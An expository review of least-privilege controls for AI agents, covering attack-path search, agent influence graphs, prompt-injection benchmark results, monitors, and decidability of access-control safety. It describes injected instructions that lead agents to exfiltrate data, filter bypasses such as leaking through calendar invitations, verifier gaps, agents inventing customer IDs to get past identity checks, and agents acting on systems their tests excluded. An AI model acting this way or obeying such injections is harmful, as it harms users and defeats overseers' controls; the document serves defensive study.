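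The 42 queries without results don't prove that those targets were safe. The search stopped at ten steps, and Shevrin and Margalit had left out the part of the algorithm that can rule out longer attacks. The model also includes only the attack methods added to it, so it can miss real attacks. It is therefore not an over-approximation of what an attacker could do, and even a complete search would prove only that the modeled methods don't work. The model can also report attacks that would fail, because it ignores firewalls and some other conditions.

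In *CloudLens*, Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024) searched the AWS configurations of 14 companies with planning software, which looks for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They found 507 users without administrator rights who could start at least one of six kinds of attack. In nearly every configuration, at least one user could hold data for ransom by encrypting it and deleting the originals. This required only permission to write stored objects and create encryption keys, provided certain protections were off. In three companies, users could also gain higher privileges.

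Most of the attack plans had two or three actions, but these include bookkeeping steps, such as choosing which user the attacker controls. One three-action plan makes only one real request, which deletes a bucket. Kazdagli and colleagues note that the plans are short because many users already had the permissions they needed. A careful review of direct permissions could therefore catch much of this danger. A search is most useful for the remaining cases, where the permissions look acceptable until someone traces what they make possible.

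Kazdagli and colleagues show that the search problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the configuration grows. They left out less common services to keep the search manageable. On a public set of 31 test cases, their tool found all 19 that involved the services it covers and missed the other 12.

### Influence between agents

A safety analysis can treat an AI agent with cloud credentials like any other user of the account, but many agents also leave work for each other in shared folders and queues. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to include other agents' permissions when assessing an agent. It uses "action" to mean an operation on a particular resource, such as writing to a queue, so an action corresponds to a permission rather than a single tool call.

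The method starts by arranging a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, its divisions below and individual resources at the ends of the branches. The distance between two different resources is

distance = *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both. The company has a depth of 0 and each division a depth of 1. *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to the resources' sensitivity, using the higher value of the two. Ignoring sensitivity, resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart and resources in the same division 1/8 apart. A resource is at distance 0 from itself.

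The analyst next draws arrows, or *arcs*, between agents. An arc can run from one agent to another if the first writes to something the second reads. Arcs can also run in both directions between agents that communicate directly, since even a reply to a request may carry instructions. For a shared resource, the analyst calculates the largest distance between anything the first agent writes and anything the second reads, and includes the arc only if this distance is at least a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's reach is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can get to by following arcs.

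Suppose that a company has an Office division and a Finance division, and uses three agents to handle bills:

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Inbox | Bill queue |
| Clerk agent | Bill queue, purchase orders | Payment requests |
| Payment agent | Payment requests, account balance | Bank transfers |

The inbox and bill queue belong to Office and have a sensitivity of 1. Everything else belongs to Finance. Purchase orders and payment requests have a sensitivity of 1.5, and the account balance and bank transfers have a sensitivity of 2.

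The mail agent writes to the bill queue and the clerk agent reads it, so there can be an arc between them. The largest relevant distance is from the bill queue to the purchase orders. These are in different divisions, so the distance is 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The clerk agent and the payment agent share the payment requests. For this pair, the largest distance is from the payment requests to the account balance. Both are in Finance, so the distance is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. The mail agent's reach therefore depends on the threshold.

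| Threshold | Arcs in the graph | Permissions in the mail agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 2 |
| 0.5 | Mail to clerk | 5 |
| 0.2 | Mail to clerk, clerk to payment | 8, including bank transfers |

The agents have the same permissions in all three rows. With a threshold of 0.5, the analysis leaves out the arc that leads to the money because the clerk and payment agents work in the same division. The distances measure how far influence extends across the company, not how much harm it could do.

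A restriction can also lower the calculated reach while making the system less safe. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the company stops the payment agent from reading the account balance. The payment agent then reads only the list of payment requests, which is at distance 0 from itself, so the arc from the clerk agent disappears. The mail agent's calculated reach falls from eight permissions to five and no longer includes bank transfers. But the payment agent still makes whatever payments are requested, now without checking the balance. The formula ignores what an agent can write when it determines the arcs that lead to that agent through a shared resource, even though agents often do damage by writing.

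Parisel checks separately for other problems, such as an agent influencing another agent that must approve its access. Those checks also use only the connections that remain after the threshold is applied. An analyst who wants a worst case can set the threshold to zero, though this produces more false alarms. Every connection is then kept, and distances no longer affect an agent's reach.

Parisel says that the threshold is a policy choice and that an arc is not evidence of a real data flow. The clerk agent might base payment requests only on purchase orders, not on the bill queue, but the graph would still connect the mail agent to the payment agent. The method also doesn't account for time, so it can't represent a rule such as "pay only after approval". Nobody has tested whether agents with a larger calculated reach cause more harm. Parisel's only demonstration is an invented company with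 ten agents. For three of them, the greatest distance between any two of their permissions quadruples once the graph adds the permissions of agents they can influence.

This approach's main advantage is that it avoids enumerating sequences. For 100 agents with 50 permissions each, comparing every pair of permissions held by different agents takes at most 24,750,000 comparisons, which a computer can do easily. The resulting graph gives less detail than a search through sequences would, because it shows which permissions an agent might influence but not what the agents could do with them or in what order.

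### Declared limits and enforced limits

These calculations depend on an accurate description of what each agent can do. If the mail agent and the payment agent can both use a temporary folder that nobody listed, the graph will lack the arc that should connect them. Agenra's misdeclared batch tool created a similar gap inside a single agent.

A safeguard may also exist only in the documentation. According to *Trivial Trojans*, MCP's documentation recommends asking the user before each tool call, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. An analysis that treats user approval as a barrier would therefore be wrong for an application that runs every call without asking.

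OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had acted on outside systems that the tests were meant to exclude. A calculation of what an agent can reach is correct only if the limits it assumes are enforced, so testers also need to try the routes that the calculation rules out.

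## Do agents with fewer tools and permissions suffer fewer successful attacks?

Agents with fewer tools usually suffer fewer successful attacks in tests, but the number of tools removed poorly predicts how much safer an agent becomes. In one benchmark, hiding nine tenths of the risky tools stopped no attacks, while two restrictions that left nearly the same number visible had quite different results. The results depended on whether the agent could make the tool call the attacker wanted when the attacker's text reached it. The evidence comes mostly from prompt injection tests, many on models from 2024.

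### Three counts and 240 injections

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, compared counts of an agent's tools with the outcomes of attacks, which Noyan's weighted measure could not do because all its test tasks were legitimate. They simulated an office with 100 tools for calendars, email and files. A tool is low-risk if it only reads, medium-risk if it changes the user's own data in a way that can be undone, and high-risk if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or involve moving money. They used three counts:

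- *Visible risky tools* is the average number of medium-risk and high-risk tools the agent can see at each step.
- The *severity-weighted* version counts a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4.
- *Unauthorized exposures* is how often, during a task, the agent can see a risky tool before it has the facts that would justify using it. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient.

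With every tool visible, the first count is 26 and the second is 95, so the office has 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium-risk ones.

The benchmark has 182 tasks. In 80 of them, a dangerous tool looks useful before the agent has authority to use it. Iyer and Babu attacked each of these tasks with three versions of an injected instruction (a plain command, a role-play and a disguised command), giving 240 trials for each method of choosing which tools the agent can see. The agent was a simple program that obeys any injected instruction if the required tool is visible. The last row of the table is the method Iyer and Babu propose.

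| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools per step | Severity-weighted | Unauthorized exposures per task | Injections that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The 10 that best match words in the request | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| All those it has the inputs to run | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next ones on the shortest path to the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
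| The next ones on a path that avoids risk, with risky tools hidden until authorized | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every legitimate task with all five methods, so they differed only in safety. Selecting tools by matching words in the request cut the number of visible risky tools by a factor of almost ten, but every injection still succeeded. Iyer and Babu wrote the 80 tasks so that the dangerous tool would look relevant, and word matching keeps tools that look relevant. If the attacks had targeted risky tools at random, hiding nine tenths of those tools would have stopped about nine tenths of the attacks.

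The last two methods differ by 0.02 visible risky tools per step, yet the shortest-path method allowed a quarter of the injections and the other allowed none. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the shortest path to the goal uses a dangerous tool as a shortcut, and the shortest-path method shows the agent that tool before the agent has authority to use it. All 60 successful injections occurred in these tasks. One exposure in each of 20 tasks, averaged over all 182, comes to 0.11, which matches the table. The average is small because most tasks have no exposure, but an attack can succeed with a single exposure.

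Severity weighting doesn't fix this, since the weighted count also fell 12-fold without any drop in successful attacks. The count of unauthorized exposures is a better measure because it reaches zero when injection success does, but above zero it is no more reliable than the other counts. It fell 14-fold between the first two methods while injection success stayed the same, then 28-fold between the third and fourth while injection success fell by two thirds.

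The lowest count of visible risky tools in the study, 0.15, came from a version of the proposed method that failed 20 of the 182 tasks. The method plans a path to the goal and adds a penalty for each risky tool on it. When the penalty was low, the plan still included the dangerous shortcuts. The method then hid the tools they required because the agent wasn't authorized to use them, which lowered the count but left the agent unable to continue.

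### What the zero depends on

The test agent always obeys injected instructions, so the injection success rate in this benchmark is the share of trials in which the targeted tool was visible. Iyer and Babu chose this agent because they reasoned that no real model could be easier to hijack. Their results therefore give a worst case for these attacks, not the rate at which a real agent would fail. They also wrote the tasks, risk labels and injections. The 25 percent is the share of shortcut tasks in the benchmark, so it would have been 50 percent if 40 of the 80 tasks had been shortcuts instead of 20.

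In the email tasks that require a reply, the last two methods both show the sending tool at the final step, yet neither had a successful injection. The test evidently concerns the step at which the injected text arrives, but a language model keeps that text in its input and could act on it several steps later, when the sending tool appears. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorization.

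The method also requires that attackers cannot create the facts that authorize a tool. When Iyer and Babu let injected text write those facts, injection success under their method rose from 0 to 25 percent, the same as for the shortest-path method. The rate went no higher because the other tasks didn't need the targeted tool at that step, so the method kept it hidden. Some of the benchmark's authorizations are also weak. For instance, reading an email counts as approval to delete it.

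Iyer and Babu repeated the last two methods with seven hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-OSS 120B and Amazon's Nova Premier. Each model called the targeted tool in exactly 25 percent of trials with the shortest-path method and in none with the proposed method. Each also completed every task that required authorization. These results confirm that a model can't call a hidden tool, but they are weak evidence of how real models behave when they have a choice. The test forced the model to pick a tool at each step where the hosting service allowed it, and the shortest-path method offers very few tools. Iyer and Babu did not try the longer tool lists with real models, so the finding that a tenfold cut stopped no attacks applies only to the obedient program.

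### AgentDojo's tool filter

AgentDojo has tested tool limits on language models since 2024. It contains 97 legitimate tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. One of its original defenses is the *tool filter*, in which a language model lists the tools the user's request requires and the agent receives only those. Because the list is made before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, injected text can't influence it.

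Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, ran the filter on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside their own defense:

| Defense | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Tool filter | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

The filter stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent completed 8 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack. The last column is less reliable, because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the task needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose contents the injection has replaced. The agent can't complete that task under any defense, so completion rates under attack are too low for all of them.

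Even a perfect tool filter would leave some attacks possible. For their tests of ToolFence, Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's attacks into 524 that require at least one tool the user's task doesn't need and 85 that use the task's own tools with different arguments, such as another recipient. A perfect filter would stop the first group, which is 86 percent of the attacks, but not the second. Those shares depend on which attacks AgentDojo's designers chose, and an attacker who knows about the filter could choose to use only attacks of the second kind.

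Results for the four settings fit this explanation. The tool filter let through 11.4 percent of attacks in banking, where the user's task often requires the payment tool, but only 1.6 percent in office work.

Restricting arguments as well as tools should reduce successful attacks further, and *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) estimates by how much. On 76 AgentDojo tasks, 9.6 percent of attacks succeeded when a language model wrote the list of allowed tools. The rate was 4.3 percent for a version that limits arguments and 2.0 percent for the full method, which also checks the order of calls. In AgentDojo's published runs, 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded on the same tasks with the tool filter.

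These comparisons are weaker than they look because the three estimates come from checking which steps in recorded runs each rule would have blocked. A live agent might find a way around a block, so the paper doesn't claim to beat the tool filter. The results do support the more modest conclusion that a simple tool list provides much of the benefit and finer rules lower the attack success rate by a few more percentage points.

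### Limits that change at each step

AgenTRIM adjusts the agent's access as a task proceeds. It labels a tool low-risk if it only reads data and high-risk if it changes something. At each step, the agent proposes tool calls. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed, and a second language model reads a short summary of the task's progress, then approves or rejects each call. If the agent proposes both kinds, the high-risk calls have to wait.

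Betser and colleagues report that the agent used 100 percent of the high-risk tools it could see, and present this as evidence that AgenTRIM gives no unnecessary access. But AgenTRIM shows a high-risk tool only when the agent has just asked for it, so the figure would be about as high for an agent that an attacker had taken over. The second model, which judges the calls, has to stop the attack, and attack success rose when Betser and colleagues removed that model.

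AgenTRIM stopped every attack in the office and travel settings and nearly every one in banking. In Slack, however, 12.7 percent of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.0 percent against the simpler tool filter. Most of the successful Slack attacks on AgenTRIM came from a single injected instruction to visit a website. Visiting a website counts as reading, so the tool for it is classed as low-risk and is always available. Betser and colleagues note that an organization could relabel such tools as high-risk.

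They also varied which tools were labeled high-risk, which comes closest to testing whether a tool count tracks risk. As they labeled more tools high-risk, attack success and the number of tasks completed both fell steadily. This is some evidence for counting tools, although it concerns the number the second model supervises, not the number the agent has. Swapping the labels, so that reading tools were high-risk and the others low-risk, made both safety and task completion worse, so it also mattered which tools the labels restricted.

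AgenTRIM's design assumes that removing tools can never increase risk, but one of its own experiments contradicts this. The experiment sent an agent 1,000 requests under three safety policies, each requiring the agent to use a particular safety tool alongside some other tool. Without AgenTRIM, the agent always broke the policy when it lacked the safety tools and never broke it when it had them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the tools an agent can call and the arguments it can pass to them. A language model writes a list of allowed calls from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. A logic solver checks each revision. The revision takes effect immediately unless it allows a call that the previous list didn't, in which case someone has to approve it.

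In one Progent example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so Progent proposes three more tools, which are approved. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack name, the rules allow it to post only to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This would require a fifth tool, for sending email, which the approver can refuse. The attack fails even though the number of allowed tools has risen from one to four.

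Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. They say the tool filter did worse because it doesn't check the arguments of tool calls.

The main experiments automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check prevented nothing. The improvement came from the language model that wrote the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the updates to loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including a request to permit every tool, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often. When a person reviewed the first list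 and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed this review.

These figures are useful for comparisons within each study, but not for ranking Progent against AgenTRIM, because the baselines differ too much. For an undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the two groups found attack success rates of 39.9 and 24.3 percent, and Betser and colleagues cite other studies that found 17 and 51 percent. Shi and colleagues also excluded two of the attackers' goals as unrealistic.

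### A leak that the benchmark missed

Attack success rates can also be wrong, because a benchmark has to decide what counts as success. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded each run of AgentDojo's office tasks by the worst thing the agent did on the attacker's behalf:

| Level | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | A harmful action that a control blocked |
| 2 | A reversible action that affects only the user |
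| 3 | An irreversible action that affects only the user |
| 4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | New access for someone else |
| 6 | A series of harmful actions of increasing severity |

With GPT-4o mini and no defense, AgentDojo's own check recorded successful attacks in 40 percent of 55 runs, and with the tool filter it recorded none. However, Owiredu-Ashley found that one of the filtered runs had reached level 4. The user had asked for a lunch event with Sarah, so the filter kept the calendar tool and removed the email tool. The attacker wanted the agent to email an outside address. The agent instead created a calendar event titled "Important message!" and invited that address. The check covered only emails, so it recorded the attack as a failure.

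The filter still reduced harmful runs from 27 of 55 to 1 of 55. The check had also missed at least five harmful runs without any defense, so the leak doesn't mean the filter is ineffective. But removing the tool an attacker asks for doesn't always prevent the effect the attacker wants. A count that classified the email tool as risky and the calendar tool as harmless would have the same flaw as AgentDojo's check.

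Grading can also show changes in the kind of harm. Another defense puts markers around text from tools and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. It lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48 to 40 percent of 50 runs, but the number of runs at level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. That difference of two runs could easily be chance, though Owiredu-Ashley presents it as a defense making the worst outcomes more common.

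The three other models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did nothing harmful in any run, even without a defense. That left no harmful behavior for a tool limit to prevent, so tests with these fixed attacks can't show whether limits help such models. The models may still be vulnerable. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 had only 25 undefended runs each, and a model that failed 11 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 25 runs without a failure.

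Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were also among the hosted models that Iyer and Babu tested, and in those tests both made the attacker's call every time the tool was visible to them. This is probably because Iyer and Babu often gave the models few other options, while in AgentDojo the models could ignore the injected text and continue the task.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

An agent blocked from taking a wrong action may still fail to find the right one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. The agents must follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. The benchmark includes no attacks, so any violations are the agent's own mistakes.

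The group tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the strictest setup, a *verifier* checks each action the agent proposes against the rules. If the action breaks a rule, the verifier sends it back with a criticism. The verifier is the same language model as the agent with different instructions, so it can make mistakes.

The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, according to the paper's abstract, though the introduction gives 94 percent as the share of runs in which it intercepted such an action. In most settings, however, the agent completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without violating a rule. After at least one blocked action, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21 percent of the simpler tasks and almost none of the complex shop tasks. The extra checking also multiplied the number of tokens used, the units of text a model processes,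 by 2.0 to 2.8.

Many of the violations came from agents that invented a customer's ID to get past the identity check. The verifier also had a large gap, because if an agent's proposals for a step failed three times, the system carried out the last one anyway so that the conversation could continue. A reference monitor would have kept refusing. These results are therefore better evidence of how poorly small models recover from criticism than of how well strict access limits work.

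They also help explain why AgenTRIM and Progent could block calls without stopping the user's tasks. In AgentDojo, the blocked call usually serves the attacker, and the agent can continue without it. In τ-bench, the blocked call is often one the task needs, made too early or with invented information. The agent then has to go back and do the missing step, which these models rarely managed. A restriction that mostly blocks calls the task needs can reduce violations and still leave customers without help.

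### What kind of count would follow risk?

A more useful count would start from a harmful effect, such as data leaving the firm, rather than from a list of tools. The analyst would count the tasks in which the agent, after reading text that an outsider could have written, can make a call that causes the effect. The best-supported measure for ordinary software similarly sorted code by whether outside input was likely to reach it.

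Suppose the mail agent reads a budget file that a supplier has edited and then emails the totals to the accountant. The task counts as exposed if the agent can email any address after reading the file, even if the sending tool is visible for only one step in ten. It doesn't count if the agent can email only the accountant, although the number of visible tools is the same. The ability to send calendar invitations to any address would also make the task exposed, because invitations can carry data out of the firm.

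Approvals would lower this count only if an attacker couldn't forge them. As with permission counts, the analyst would also have to report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

Iyer and Babu measured something close to this by recording whether the targeted tool was visible at the moment of injection. But they followed one tool at a time, so they would have missed the calendar invitation. To count effects, someone must list the harms that matter and every call that can cause each of them, and that list can be as incomplete as the older lists of attack surface components.

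Such a count would reflect the worst case, not the average loss. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same tools in the same AgentDojo tasks, so they would have the same number of exposed tasks, although one followed many of the attackers' instructions and the other followed none. Estimating how often attacks will succeed still requires testing the model.

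## When do restrictions make a safety question decidable?

Restrictions make a safety question decidable when they limit how permissions can change. Reducing the number of permissions isn't enough, because the question can be undecidable even for a system that starts with one user and three permissions.

A question is *decidable* if some procedure answers every instance of it correctly and always finishes. The best-known undecidable question is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers every case correctly. Some cases are still easy, such as a one-line program with no loops, which will stop.

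### A matrix that changes

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a procedure could always determine how far a permission might spread. They described a system's permissions as an *access matrix*, with a row for each *subject* (a user or program that can act) and a column for each *object* (anything a subject can act on, including other subjects). Each cell lists that subject's rights over that object.

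In one example, two programs called Sam and Joe start with no rights. Sam creates two files, then lets Joe execute one and read the other.

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through *commands*. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. The six possible operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, the command that shares a file checks that Sam owns it and then enters "read" in Joe's cell. Commands have no loops and can't test whether a right is absent.

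Harrison and colleagues call it a *leak* when a command enters a right in a cell that didn't have it before. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can leak a given right. Almost every useful system leaks in this sense, because owners can share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. For a company with several AI agents, an analyst might delete the human administrators and ask whether the agents could spread the right to make payments among themselves.

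An analyst often has a question about one cell, such as whether the mail agent can ever gain the right to make payments from the main account. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the 1976 paper's method for turning a question about a particular object into the general one, which they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. They proved separately that the question is also undecidable for a named subject, object and right.

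### Why no procedure always works

The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any computer program. It uses a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one square and follows a table of rules to write a new symbol, move one square left or right, and possibly change its internal state.

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
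|---|---|
| A square of the tape | A subject |
| The next square | Another subject, which the first one owns |
| The symbol in a square | A right that the subject has over itself |
| The machine's position and state | A further right that the subject at that position has over itself |
| A rule for moving | A command |

Suppose that under one rule, the machine writes Y, moves right and enters state *p* when it is in state *q* and reads X. The matching command checks that a subject has the rights *q* and X over itself and owns the next subject. It then replaces *q* and X with Y and gives the next subject the right *p* over itself. If the machine is at the end of the tape used so far, a different command creates a new subject and adds it to the chain.

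At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that always answered the safety question would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Harrison and colleagues add that the safety question is undecidable even for a single, suitably chosen set of commands, with only the starting matrix varying. But they stress that an engineer may still be able to prove a particular system safe, and they advise looking for restricted systems in which a procedure for deciding safety exists.

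### What each restriction buys

The proof needs commands with several tests and operations, and an unlimited supply of new subjects. Removing one of these features can make the question decidable, though not necessarily easy.

| Restriction | Can a procedure always decide safety? | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed | No | – |
| Same, with at most two tests per command | No | – |
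| Same, with at most one test per command | Yes | Not given in these sources |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| One operation per command | Yes | NP-complete if the commands vary |
| Take-grant rules only | Yes | Linear time |

Allowing *one operation per command* works because it limits how long the shortest leak can be. With *g* rights, *S* subjects and *O* objects (including the subjects), Harrison and colleagues put the limit at

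*g* × (*S* + 1) × (*O* + 1) + 1

commands. For 4 rights, 10 subjects and 50 objects, that is 2,245. If no sequence up to that length leaks the right, no longer one will either.

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in this argument, which assumed that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. If a subject already has a right, a command that enters it causes a leak under the 1976 definition only if another command has deleted it first. Their corrected limit for the same example is 2,580 commands in the worst case, so the question remains decidable.

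The problem is *NP-complete* when the commands are part of the input. A proposed leak can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For any fixed set of commands, Harrison and colleagues give a method whose running time grows only as a power of the matrix's size. However, limiting each command to one operation is too severe for real systems, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two.

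*Banning creation* fixes the number of cells, so only finitely many matrices are possible, as lecture slides from Purdue University note. The safety question is then decidable, because a procedure can in principle examine every matrix. But 10 subjects, 50 objects and 4 rights give 2,000 yes-or-no facts, and so 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices. The problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method can take exponential time. Safety questions about real computers are also decidable, because their storage is finite, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them easy.

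*Limiting the tests* a command can make helps only if the limit is very strict. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* recounts a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo that, in a system where nobody ever loses a right, safety is decidable if commands can make only one test but undecidable if they can make two. UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), a course handout, adds that with one test per command, safety stays decidable even if commands can delete rights, as long as they can't destroy subjects or objects. A rule that lets an agent share a folder if it owns the folder and the recipient is on the same team already makes two tests.

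### Take-grant: a fast test

The *take-grant model* fixes the commands in advance and lets only the starting permissions vary. It represents permissions as a graph, where an arrow from one item to another is labeled with the rights the first has over the second. The *take* right over an item lets a subject copy any right that item holds, and the *grant* right lets the subject give the item any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new items and remove rights.

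Suppose a planning agent has the grant right over a helper agent, and the helper can read the payroll. The planner can gain access to the payroll in four steps, even though it has no take right over the helper and so seems able only to give it rights. The steps follow an example in Snyder (1980), *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. In this model, a passive item such as a folder can hold rights for others to take.

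| Step | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create | The planner creates a folder and has the take and grant rights over it |
| 2 | Grant | The planner gives the helper the grant right over the folder |
| 3 | Grant | The helper gives the folder the right to read the payroll |
| 4 | Take | The planner takes that right from the folder |

An analyst can answer the question without finding this sequence. If every item that holds rights at the start is a subject, the planner can gain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to a subject that has that right. Here the chain is a single arrow from planner to helper. Chains that pass through passive items need further checks, because those items can't act and some combinations of arrows can't transfer the right.

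The test's running time grows in proportion to the number of items and arrows in the graph, while the time to search through sequences could grow far faster. Subjects can still create new items without limit, but the test needs only the starting graph.

Removing the planner's grant right over the helper prevents the planner from ever gaining the right to read the payroll. If the planner instead lost its right to read 50 unrelated files, the permission count would fall much further, but whether it could gain the right to read the payroll wouldn't change.

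The four steps need the helper's cooperation. Snyder gives another linear-time test for *theft*, in which someone gains a right even though none of its original holders grants it to anyone. The planner can't steal access to the payroll, because nobody has the take right over the helper. This offers little protection if the helper reads untrusted text, since a planted instruction could cause it to grant the right. An analyst who wants a worst case should assume that every agent cooperates.

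The test also covers only rights, so it misses the difference between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro described. For example, the helper could copy the payroll into a file that the planner can read. Bishop handles this with separate rules that trace how information could flow through reading and writing.

The restrictions that make the model fast to analyze also make it inflexible. A subject with the grant right can pass on anything it holds, so an operator can't let an agent share its right to read files without also letting it share its right to make payments. Few companies would accept this limit in their real access rules.

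### Predicting an agent and stopping it

The safety question for access matrices concerns which rights a subject could gain. The December 2025 survey *SoK* addresses behavior instead. It compares predicting an agent's actions to the halting problem, and turns the comparison into a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether the agent will ever generate a forbidden action on some input.

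The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists. For any program and input, we can write an agent with instructions to ignore all outside messages, simulate the program on that input and delete the computer's root folder if the program halts. The agent's permissions forbid that deletion, so the agent is unsafe exactly when the program halts. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

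The proof requires agents that can simulate any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A real language model makes mistakes and can read only a limited amount of text at once, although outside storage gives it more memory. The theorem rules out any single checker that works for every agent, but some agents are easy to judge, such as the survey's example of an agent that does nothing.

The theorem also concerns only what an agent will attempt. If a reference monitor refuses every request to delete the root folder, the folder survives whether or not the agent in the proof makes such a request. The theorem shows only that nobody can predict every violation, although the survey presents it as a failure of fixed permissions.

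The survey also argues against checks that consider one step at a time. Listing the files in a folder is harmless, but it may prepare for deleting them, and a monitor would have to simulate the agent to foresee the deletion. But if deletion is forbidden, the monitor can refuse when the agent requests it. The objection is stronger when every step is allowed. A monitor that permits each call in STAC's archive example will permit the whole sequence, which destroys the only copy of a document.

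The operator could add a rule against deleting the last copy of a document, and the monitor would then have to track copies. But Roşu proves in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that checking a run against a rule of the form "this bad thing never happens" can be arbitrarily hard. A monitor also can't enforce some rules by refusing calls. For example, refusing a call can't stop a deadline from passing.

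*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* accounts for this difference by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. It shows that whether a monitor can enforce a given rule is decidable, but PSPACE-complete, for rules that need only a fixed amount of memory, such as "approval must come before sending". The question is undecidable for *context-free* rules, which can involve nesting of any depth. An example is a requirement that an agent close all its sessions in the reverse of the order it opened them.

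If an allowed call runs arbitrary code whose effects the monitor can't observe, the question of what the allowed calls can do is undecidable in general, because it includes the halting problem. If an allowed call can change permissions, the monitor may enforce the current access matrix perfectly while the agent works toward a more dangerous one. An operator can prevent this by withholding every call that edits policies, takes on roles or creates other agents, so that the agent's rights change only if someone else changes them.

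### Policies that a solver can check

Amazon's policy tools avoid the problem of changing permissions by checking only what the current policies allow. Like Quacky, Zelkova translates a policy into a formula, but it uses a solver only to check whether any request satisfies the formula. To check whether a stranger can read a file, for example, it adds the condition that the requester is a stranger. The solver either finds such a request or shows that none exists.

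Amazon's policy language allows wildcards, exceptions and conditions, but each rule only compares the details of one request with fixed values or patterns. A policy can't run a loop or carry out a series of commands, so it is much simpler than a program, and simpler than the command systems that Harrison and colleagues studied.

Several policies may apply to the same request, and checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read from a storage bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace. Ace's own policy allows it to read the bucket. The request succeeds because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace, but a check that looked only for Ace in the bucket's policy would deny it.

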